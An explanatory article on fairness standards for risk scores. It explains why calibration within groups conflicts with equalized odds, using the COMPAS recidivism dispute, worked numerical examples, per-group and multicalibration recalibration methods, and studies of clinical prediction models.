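# Calibrating risk scores within demographic groups, and why this conflicts with equalized odds

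## Two standards of fairness for a risk score

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, developing a disease or committing another crime. Lenders, hospitals and courts use these scores to decide whom to lend to, whom to examine further or whom to hold in jail before trial. A developer fits a model to the records of people whose outcomes are known, then applies it to people whose outcomes are not yet known. In what follows, a score is a number between 0 and 1, read as a probability. People who have the predicted outcome are called positives and everyone else is called a negative, so in a courtroom the positives are the defendants who later commit another crime.

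Every risk score makes some mistakes, and much of the research on whom they affect uses two standards of fairness. Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. For example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 should turn out positive, whether they are women or men, Black or white. Equalized odds requires that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of a wrong prediction, whatever their group. An imperfect score cannot meet both standards when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about software that American courts use to rate defendants.

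### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that Northpointe sold to courts and corrections departments. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that items such as poverty and joblessness can correlate with race, and that accuracy falls without them. The program rates each defendant's risk of recidivism, meaning a further offense, as a whole number from 1 to 10. It labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

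ProPublica's companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal violations, and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. After dropping people with less than two years of follow-up, they had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

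| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

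Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion. The company's argument compares defendants with similar scores instead of defendants with the same outcome, and the same table supports it. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, 63% had a new arrest; of the 854 white defendants with such a score, 59% did. A judge who relied on such a score would be right about equally often for either group. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently, in a passage that ProPublica quoted in its reply.

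Outside researchers soon backed the company on this point. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed 5,278 of the defendants. In the low band, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, compared individual scores and found, for example, that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a 7 reoffended. The rates don't match exactly, especially in the low band, but Black defendants had new arrests slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the tool exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

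Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. The second objection matters little, because the disparity grew when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to have such a score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found unequal error rates across the range of possible cutoffs.

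In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% had the wrong criminal record attached. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the two-year recidivism files, which many later studies have reused. Arrests also differ from crimes, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods may produce more arrests for the same behavior. These problems are good reasons to be careful with the exact percentages, but they don't explain the dispute, because both sides used the same records and largely agreed on the numbers.

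People still argue about the case ten years later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the 2016 figures and concludes that both parties were right because they were measuring different things. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies causal methods to the COMPAS data and estimates a racial bias of 12% to 19%, depending on the method. This estimate is an attempt to measure the effect of race itself, which ProPublica's and Northpointe's percentages cannot measure. Broward County officials told ProPublica in 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores.

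### A small example, and the terms

Messy real data can hide how the two standards conflict, so this example uses invented numbers that work out exactly. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people and a model that gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.8 | 500 (400 positive, 100 negative) | 250 (200 positive, 50 negative) |
| People who score 0.2 | 500 (100 positive, 400 negative) | 750 (150 positive, 600 negative) |
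| All positives | 500 | 350 |
| All negatives | 500 | 650 |

A group's **base rate**, μ, is the share of its members who are positive. Here it is 0.50 in group 1 and 0.35 in group 2. In the Broward data it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

**Calibration within groups** holds if, in each group and for each score p, a fraction p of the people with that score are positive:

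P(positive | score = p, group) = p.

The score in the example is calibrated within each group. Among people who score 0.8, 400 of 500 in group 1 and 200 of 250 in group 2 are positive, which is 80% in both groups. Among people with the lower score, 100 of 500 in group 1 and 150 of 750 in group 2 are positive, which is 20% in both groups.

Calibration within groups protects people from scores that overstate or understate the risk of their group. Suppose that among those who scored 0.8, 80% were positive in one group but only 60% in the other. Members of the second group would then face treatment meant for riskier people. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Fairness and Calibration* that such a tool would also give judges an undesirable incentive to consider a defendant's race when interpreting the score.

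Authors use "calibration" in a stronger and a weaker sense, and the COMPAS literature mostly uses the weaker. Chouldechova calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending in each group, whatever that chance is. A COMPAS score of 7 can meet this definition but not the formula above, because 7 is not a probability. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) converts the ten COMPAS scores to probabilities by replacing each with the share of all defendants at that score, Black and white together, who reoffended.

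Calibration also doesn't measure how informative a score is. A model that gave every member of group 1 that group's base rate, 0.50, and every member of group 2 its base rate, 0.35, would be perfectly calibrated within groups but couldn't distinguish between members of the same group. This is the base-rate predictor, which Pleiss and colleagues call the trivial classifier.

An institution usually acts on a score by picking a **cutoff** and flagging everyone at or above it. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 flags only the people who score 0.8. **Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are positive, which is 80% in both groups. Equal precision means that flagged people are equally likely to be positive in either group. Northpointe defended this property under the name predictive parity.

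Precision is close to calibration but not the same, as Chouldechova notes. The two agree in the example only because everyone with a flag has the same score. If most flagged people in one group scored 0.9 and most in the other scored 0.6, both groups could be perfectly calibrated, but precision would be near 90% in the first and near 60% in the second.

Error rates instead start from the actual outcome and measure how often the decision was wrong. The **false-positive rate** is the share of negatives who are flagged, which is 100 of 500 (20%) in group 1 and 50 of 650 (7.7%) in group 2. The **false-negative rate** is the share of positives who are not flagged, which is 100 of 500 (20%) in group 1 and 150 of 350 (42.9%) in group 2.

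Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because the same people appear in both calculations. In Broward County, 805 Black defendants had a medium or high score and no new arrest. They make up 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest (the false-positive rate) and 37% of the Black defendants with a medium or high score (one minus precision). ProPublica confused the two measures in its reply to Northpointe, where it gave 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* Black and white defendants whom the tool had misclassified. The correct shares are 37% and 41%, so the tool misclassified a larger share of the higher-risk white defendants.

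Cutoffs are a nuisance in theoretical work, because every choice of cutoff yields a different pair of error rates. Pleiss and colleagues therefore use versions that need none. The **generalized false-positive rate** is the average score among negatives. In group 1 it is

(100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.32,

and in group 2 it is (50 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.2) / 650, or about 0.25. The **generalized false-negative rate** is the average of one minus the score among positives, which comes to 0.32 in group 1 and about 0.46 in group 2. If a model only ever gave scores of 0 and 1, these would be the ordinary error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, have the same idea under different names: balance for the negative class when the average score among negatives is equal across groups, and balance for the positive class when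 the average among positives is.

**Equalized odds** comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their definition is that the prediction must be independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed. For a yes-or-no decision that amounts to two equations,

P(flag | negative, group 1) = P(flag | negative, group 2),

P(flag | positive, group 1) = P(flag | positive, group 2),

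or in other words equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. For a score, the full definition requires negatives to have the same spread of scores in both groups, and likewise positives, and then the error rates match at every cutoff. Equal generalized rates are a weaker demand, because only the averages have to agree. Hardt and colleagues also define a relaxation, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favorable outcome: those who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one, and the condition leaves open what happens to those who would default.

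In court, equalized odds protects defendants who will not reoffend. They should not run a greater risk of detention because of the group they belong to. Kleinberg and colleagues object to one group's negatives consistently getting higher scores, because these people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." Who benefits from equal false-negative rates depends on what a flag leads to. In bail decisions, unequal rates mean that one group's reoffenders get more leniency, while in medicine they mean that a larger share of one group's sick patients go untreated.

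Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives lenders a reason to collect better data. A lender that predicts well for the majority and badly for a minority can ordinarily leave the minority to bear the errors. Under equalized odds, the lender has to accept the same error rates for both groups, so its poor predictions for the minority cost it money.

A risk score can meet either standard without meeting the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system like COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees the score wants to know what it implies about the outcome, while a defendant who will never reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway.

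In the example, the judge has nothing to object to, because the score is calibrated in both groups and precision is 80% in each. Yet a negative in group 1 is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a negative in group 2, and a positive in group 2 is more than twice as likely to be missed as a positive in group 1. Group 1, which has the higher base rate, is in the same position as Black defendants in Broward County. More careful scoring could not remove this discrepancy and keep the calibration, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can have both calibration within groups and equal generalized error rates only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

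## Checking and recalibrating a score within each group

Many scores in use are not calibrated within groups. An institution can often correct this without the developer's help, because recalibration changes only the scores, not the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. Their contracts generally forbid them to inspect or change the model, but they receive its scores and can adjust them.

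Checking and recalibrating a score requires records of each person's score, group and actual outcome. The records should not come from the people whose data trained the model, because a model usually predicts its training data better than new data. The analyst splits the records in two, using the first part to measure the miscalibration and fit a correction, and the second to test whether the correction works on new people.

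### Comparing scores with outcomes

The quickest check is to compare the average score in each group with the share of its members who are positive. In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000, suppose a faulty tool scores group 1 correctly but gives group 2 scores of 0.4 and 0.1 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The average score in group 1 is 0.50, equal to its base rate. The average in group 2 is (250 × 0.4 + 750 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.175, half its base rate of 0.35.

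In a real audit of an intensive-care mortality model, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports the same kind of gap, 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before deployment.

A group's average score can match its observed share of positives even when the scores are wrong, because scores that are too high for some members cancel scores that are too low for others. The analyst therefore draws a calibration curve for each group, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. If the group is calibrated, the curve runs along the diagonal. Where the curve falls below the diagonal, the scores are too high. Few people have exactly the same score, so the analyst either sorts people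 into bands of similar scores or uses a statistical smoother to draw the curve.

Two numbers describe the position and tilt of the curve. They come from fitting this equation to the group's outcomes:

logit P(positive) = α + β · logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The **calibration intercept**, α, should be 0, and the **calibration slope**, β, should be 1. A negative intercept means the scores are too high overall, and a positive one means they are too low. Many analysts fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together, so they understate the differences in risk between people. For group 2 under the faulty tool, α is about 2.01 and β is about 1.55, so its scores are too low and too close together.

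The **expected calibration error** measures how far off the scores are, whatever the direction:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |o_b − s_b|.

Here n is the size of the group, n_b is the number of its members in band b, s_b is their average score, and o_b is the share of them who are positive. For group 2, the measure is 0.25 × |0.8 − 0.4| + 0.75 × |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.175. Medical studies often use a related measure, the integrated calibration index, which averages the distance between a smoothed curve and the diagonal.

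Both measures are averages and can hide a range of scores where calibration is poor. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients and found that the worst band in a group was off by 0.34 on average, about five times the average calibration error. Chance probably explains part of this, since the median group had only 308 patients across ten bands.

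Each of these numbers needs a margin of uncertainty, usually computed with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a sample of the same size from the group's records, with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After repeating this a few hundred times, the analyst reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends publishing such an interval with the curve for each group, so that experts in the field can judge which differences matter.

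### How small groups and bands mislead

Expected calibration error tends to be too high, especially in small groups. Even if a score is exactly right, chance will push the observed share of positives above or below it, and the absolute value in the formula counts both as error. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding. If the true gap is zero and the estimate of it has a standard error of σ, the average absolute gap is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In a band where 35% of people are positive, this average gap is almost 4 percentage points with 100 people and 0.4 points with 10,000.

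Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model of death after a heart attack to 8,830 patients from a large trial, then evaluated it on random samples of other patients from the trial. The same model's integrated calibration index averaged 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 and 4.4 in samples of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 in the small samples, so an analyst who compared a minority of 500 with a majority of 32,000 could easily report a serious disparity where there was none.

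Researchers have seen this in medical imaging. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that many calibration measures favored light-skinned over dark-skinned people, but traced the differences to the groups' different sizes. For this reason, *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing subgroups, describes expected calibration error as poorly suited to such comparisons.

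The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because folding affects every resample too, so the interval shifts upward and can never include zero, even for a perfect model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose shrinking the observed errors by a common factor until adding back the expected noise reproduces what the analyst saw. In the samples of 500, this lowered the index from 13.0 to 6.7, much better but still well above the 3.9 that the same method gave with 32,000 patients. A cruder check is to draw samples from the majority group that are the same size as the minority group and see how large the error looks in them.

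Sometimes a group is too small for any conclusion. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* applied a stroke model to Jewish and Arab patients in northern Israel. The model, which ignored group membership, predicted 15.6 deaths among the Arab patients, and 10 occurred. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.19, so the model may have overstated their risk almost threefold or slightly understated it. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* analyzed records of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia and left out groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data, but uncertainty still made reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible.

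The choice of bands affects the measured calibration error. Wide bands understate it because errors within a band can cancel. Suppose that half the people in a band score 0.42 and 32% of them are positive, while the other half score 0.58 and 68% are positive. The average score is 0.50 and half the people are positive, so the band adds nothing to the calibration error, although every score in it is off by 10 percentage points. Very narrow bands overstate the error. Someone alone in a band with a score of 0.3 adds a gap of 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the outcome, however good the score is.

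Roy and colleagues computed the error for 1,248 simulated groups twice, once with bands of equal width and once with bands that held equal numbers of people. The average errors were 0.069 and 0.076, and the two methods ranked the groups in nearly the same order. But for one group the results differed by 0.069, as much as the average error with equal-width bands. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* uses as many bands as it can while the curve keeps rising and each band holds at least 10 people, rather than a fixed number.

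### Three corrections

An analyst who finds real miscalibration should ask what caused it before correcting it. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticizes researchers for skipping this step. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, which overstated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers adjusted the model to those groups' average risk factors and disease rates without discussing why it had failed.

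The right response to miscalibration can depend on its cause. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that effective treatment can make a sound model look wrong. If doctors treat the high-scoring members of a group and the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted outcome, and the model seems to overstate their risk. Lowering the scores to match could deny later patients the treatment that kept the rate low. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

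If a correction still makes sense, the analyst fits one for each group. **Platt scaling** uses the same equation as the calibration intercept and slope,

logit(p') = a + b · logit(p),

where p is the old score and p' the new one. For group 2 under the faulty tool, a = 2.01 and b = 1.55 turn 0.4 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2. The method has to learn only two numbers per group, which makes it the natural choice when a group has a few hundred people. In an even smaller group, the analyst can fix b at 1 and learn only a, or give up on a separate correction. One of the methods that McConvey and colleagues tested falls back on the pooled baseline for very small groups.

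Platt scaling can only shift and stretch the scores, so it won't remove other bends in the calibration curve. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* corrected the intercept and slope of four diabetes scores separately in African and European cohorts. The slopes all moved close to 1, as expected, but in a Swedish cohort one score was still off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the best score.

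**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the curve never goes down. It sorts the group's members by score, and wherever people with higher scores have a lower share of positives than the people just below them, it merges the two sets and assigns everyone in them the combined share. It repeats this until no reversals remain. The resulting step function can fit any rising shape, but in a small group it also fits the noise.

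This makes isotonic regression better suited to thousands of people than to hundreds. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* used it for a depression model, with about 80,000 people available for the correction. For the Catalan records, with fewer than 500 people available, it used beta calibration, a close relative of Platt scaling. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that isotonic regression improved its model's Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, from 0.218 to 0.185. These corrections were for everyone together, and correcting each group separately would require comparable numbers of people in every group.

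**Histogram binning** is the simplest of the three. The analyst divides the scores into bands and replaces every score in a band with the share of the group's members in that band who are positive. This works well for a tool that gives only a few different scores, such as the ten COMPAS ratings, and anyone can look up the new scores in a table. On a finer scale it loses information, because everyone in a band gets the same new score. Each band also needs many people. With 20 people in a band and a true rate of 50%, the new score could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

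The last step is to repeat all the checks on the records set aside at the start, because a correction always looks good on the data used to fit it. Histogram binning, for example, has a calibration error of exactly zero on that data if the analyst reuses the same bands. Large studies have enough records to be strict about this. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues recalibrated two clinical models on more than a million records each, kept 30% for testing and considered only groups of at least 5,000. Their groups overlapped, which requires a different method from the ones described here.

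### Who passes the cutoff

Platt scaling with a positive b is an increasing function, so it keeps a group's members in the same order. The new score therefore separates the group's positives from its negatives exactly as well as the old one. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two members. Histogram binning can reverse the order if a higher band contains a smaller share of positives than a lower band.

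Most institutions act on a fixed cutoff, and recalibration moves some people across it. In group 2, a corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an old score of 0.21, so recalibrating the group and keeping the cutoff at 0.5 has the same effect as keeping the old scores and lowering the group's cutoff to 0.21. The 250 people who used to score 0.4 are now flagged, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

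The table shows what happens to group 2 at a cutoff of 0.5. It includes a second faulty tool, which errs in the other direction, giving scores of 0.9 and 0.55 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2.

| | People flagged | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2, scores of 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Group 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.55 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| Group 2 after recalibration | 250 | 42.9% | 7.7% |
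| Group 1 | 500 | 20% | 20% |

The first tool misses every positive in group 2. If a flag leads to medical treatment, none of the group's sick members get it. Recalibration cuts group 2's false-negative rate from 100% to 42.9% and the gap between the groups from 80 percentage points to 22.9.

The second tool misses 20% of the positives in group 1 but none in group 2, because it flags everyone in group 2. Recalibration turns this 20-point gap in favor of group 2 into a 22.9-point gap against it. It also does a lot of good, because the tool now flags only 50 of group 2's 650 negatives instead of all of them. But someone who looked only at the gap in missed positives would conclude that recalibration had made things slightly worse.

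Recalibrating either tool produces identical scores, because both tools separate the group's members in the same way. Recalibration removes bias in the level of risk a score represents. This may also bring error rates closer together between groups, as it does with the first tool, but the method isn't designed to do so.

Simulations by Roy and colleagues suggest that whether recalibrating within groups narrows the gap in error rates is a matter of luck. They applied Platt scaling by insurance group in 48 runs covering 16 simulated diseases, and measured the largest difference between groups in either error rate. This difference shrank in 19 runs, grew in 28 and stayed the same in one. For diabetes, the average calibration error fell from 0.072 to 0.055, while the difference in error rates rose from 0.544 to 0.561, an increase well within the noise. The patients are artificial, so the exact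 split is weak evidence about any real hospital.

### Why a score that ignores group membership can be miscalibrated

A model can be miscalibrated within groups even if group membership isn't one of its inputs. Suppose that two groups are equally large and that, among people with identical records, 30% are positive in one group and 10% in the other. A model trained only on the records will give all of these people the average, 0.2, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, the score will be 0.28, which is 0.02 too low for the majority and 0.18 too high for the minority.

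Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when this happens. Even with unlimited data, the best score that ignores group membership is a weighted average,

P(positive | features) = Σ P(positive | features, group) · P(group | features),

where the sum runs over the groups. Their analysis gives two situations in which such a score is still calibrated within groups. In one, the features explain the whole difference between the groups, so that people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. In the other, the features nearly reveal the group, so that one of the weights is close to 1 and the average mixes almost nothing.

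In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, scores that ignored group membership were miscalibrated by group in all the other situations, and adding group membership as an input always fixed this. In census data, the miscalibration was small, both for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and for predicting whether they had public health insurance. It affected nearly all racial and ethnic groups in the insurance task, but only the group labeled "Other" in the income task. Adding race as an input did not fix the problem for that group, but fitting a separate model to each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the single model fitted this group badly because the group had few members in the data.

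Fixing calibration can make error rates unequal. For example, a disease may be more common in one group but look the same in both groups, and healthy people may also look alike in both. A model that ignores group membership then gives sick people the same spread of scores in each group, and does the same for healthy people, so it satisfies equalized odds at every cutoff. But its scores are too low for the group with more disease. Adding group membership to the model, or recalibrating by group, raises that group's scores and lowers the other's. This calibrates the scores within each group but makes the error rates unequal.

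In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery and predicted whether their cancer would return within three years. It returned in 9.5% of white patients and 13.8% of Black patients. A model without race had a calibration slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, so it overstated risk for low-risk Black patients and understated it for high-risk ones. Including race as an input lowered the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

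At a cutoff of 5%, including race in the model widened the gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates among four racial and ethnic groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while the gap in false-negative rates narrowed slightly, from 8.9 to 7.6. Khor and colleagues concluded that including race had made the model fairer by several measures. That seems reasonable for a screening decision in which a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but it would be harder to defend if a flag led to something harmful.

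When Khor and colleagues let every risk factor have a different effect in each group, calibration worsened for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Their calibration slope dropped to 0.58, meaning that their scores were far too extreme. The data contained only 490 such patients, too few to estimate that many separate effects reliably.

Including group membership can also raise the number of missed cases in a disadvantaged group. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used emergency visits to a Boston hospital to train models with and without race as an input. Accuracy was 76.8% either way, but including race lowered the average score of Black patients by 3.1 points and that of Hispanic patients by 5.0. The false-negative rate rose from 46.5% to 56.8% for Black patients and from 51.1% to 61.1%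 for Hispanic patients. Because the models predict whether doctors will admit someone, they may also learn any bias in doctors' past decisions.

A score that leaves out race can still affect racial groups unequally. The American Heart Association's newer equation for cardiovascular risk uses sex but not race, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* reports that Black adults disproportionately lose eligibility for statins and blood-pressure drugs under it. Separate models by race have mixed results, as the examples above would suggest. For kidney disease, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* found that they had better calibration and more equal precision for Black and white patients, but the two error rates shifted differently in each group.

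### Recalibrating deployed hospital models

Most of this evidence comes from models that were not in use. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) studied a model that five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used since 2020. Every day it estimates the chance that each patient is malnourished, and dietitians use the scores to decide whom to see first. The study used the dietitians' diagnoses as the actual outcomes.

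The model greatly overestimated the risk of malnutrition. Across nearly 50,000 patients from 2021 and 2022, the calibration intercept was −1.17, and it was much worse for women (−1.49) than for men (−0.88). Putting these intercepts into the calibration equation gives about an 18% chance of malnutrition for a woman with a score of 0.5 and 29% for a man with the same score. The difference between Black patients (−1.07) and white patients (−1.17) was smaller. The model separated malnourished from other patients about equally well in both racial groups, so checking only that would not have revealed the problem.

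Liou and colleagues fitted a logistic correction, the same formula as Platt scaling, to all these patients together and tested it on 17,278 patients admitted in 2023. The average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal fell from 0.24 to 0.01 for women, from 0.15 to 0.02 for men, from 0.17 to 0.01 for Black patients and from 0.20 to 0.02 for white patients. The intercepts for women and men ended up only 0.11 apart. This is puzzling because a shared correction gives a woman and a man with the same old score the same new one, so it should have preserved most of the difference between the intercepts. Either the patients changed between the two periods or the correction differed in practice between groups.

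Recalibration improved the scores, but the model missed many more cases. The overall false-negative rate rose from 25% to 65%, while the false-positive rate fell from 26% to 7%. The model now missed 73% of women with malnutrition. Before recalibration it had missed a smaller share of women than of men, but since 73% is above the overall rate, it must now miss a larger share of women. The same reversal occurred with the second faulty tool in the example, but here it happened in a working hospital system. Liou and colleagues expect that lower cutoffs would catch more cases. A hospital that recalibrates a score should also choose new cutoffs, because the old ones were set for scores that corresponded to different levels of risk.

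Newer projects have mostly been cautious about correcting scores separately for each group. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* recalibrated a fall-risk model once for all patients of a mental health and learning disability service, on the grounds that a single correction is simpler and more consistent. It then checked the result by sex. A single correction is a sensible default when groups are small or the model's errors run in the same direction for each group, but it can't help when the same score corresponds to different actual risks in different groups.

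The University of California, Davis, faced that second problem with a model that selects patients for extra support from care managers. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) checked the model on 114,311 people and found that, relative to white patients, it underestimated the risk of hospitalization for Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients, as well as for people in poorer neighborhoods. The care managers contact patients above a certain percentile of risk. Because the cutoff is a percentile rather than a fixed score, raising one group's scores pushes some members of other groups below it, even if their own scores stay the same.

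## Recalibrating for many overlapping groups

A score that is calibrated for men and for women can still be miscalibrated for subgroups of men and women. Suppose a population has 250 young men, 250 old men, 250 young women and 250 old women, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.3. The table shows the share of each group that is positive.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 40% | 30% |
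| Old | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An analyst who checks the score by sex and then by age finds nothing to correct, because 30% of each group is positive, which matches the score. Yet the score is 10 percentage points too high for young men and old women, and 10 points too low for young women and old men. With a treatment cutoff of 0.35, nobody gets treated, including the 500 people who have a 40% risk.

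With two yes-or-no attributes, the analyst can recalibrate each of the four combinations separately. Ten such attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would have an average of about ten people in each, too few to measure the error reliably. The analyst then needs a method that corrects large groups and their combinations together, wherever there are enough people to measure the error.

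### The multicalibration algorithm

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed such a method in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. **Multicalibration** requires a score to be calibrated, within some tolerance α, in every group on a list. The groups can overlap and don't have to be defined by race or sex. The list can include any group that a simple rule can pick out from the records, such as people over 60 with diabetes.

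The algorithm can start from any model's scores:

1. List the groups and divide the scores into bands, for example of width 0.1. The members of one group whose scores fall in one band form a cell.
2. In every cell that has enough people, compare the average score with the share who are positive.
3. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to the score of everyone in the cell, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
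4. Sort people into bands again, because some scores have changed, and return to step 2. Stop when no cell is off by more than α.
5. Give everyone in a band the band's average score.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the list for the example contains men, women, the young, the old and the four combinations. The four large groups pass the first check, but young men fail, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.2. The men who still score 0.3 are all old, and 40% of them are positive, so the cell of men in that band now fails too. After four shifts, everyone has the correct score.

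To score new people, the institution has to save the list of shifts and apply them in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode leaves out this step.

It may seem that the algorithm could go on forever, since correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. It stops because every shift brings the scores closer to people's true probabilities. Let p_i be person i's true probability and s_i their score, and measure the total error as Σ(p_i − s_i)². If the scores in a cell of n people are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each of them reduces the total by

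Σ(p_i − s_i)² − Σ(p_i − s_i − δ)² = 2δ · nδ − nδ² = nδ².

The total starts at no more than N, the size of the population, and can't fall below zero. If every corrected cell contains at least a fraction β of the population, each shift removes more than α²βN, so there can be at most 1/(α²β) shifts. In the example, the total starts at 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 and each shift removes 250 × 0.1² = 2.5, so there are exactly four shifts. With real data, the algorithm must estimate δ and each shift removes somewhat less, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the algorithm still stops.

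The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make a model less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) summarizes the result by saying that the correction can only lower the average squared error. This assumes that the measured errors are real, because adjusting scores to fit chance errors makes them worse for new people.

The tolerance α and the minimum cell size control this risk. A smaller α sets a stricter calibration target but leads to more shifts, and below a certain point the algorithm is correcting noise. A lower minimum size extends the protection to smaller groups, whose error is harder to measure. A tolerance of 0.01 makes little sense in a cell of 100 people, where chance alone usually causes a larger gap.

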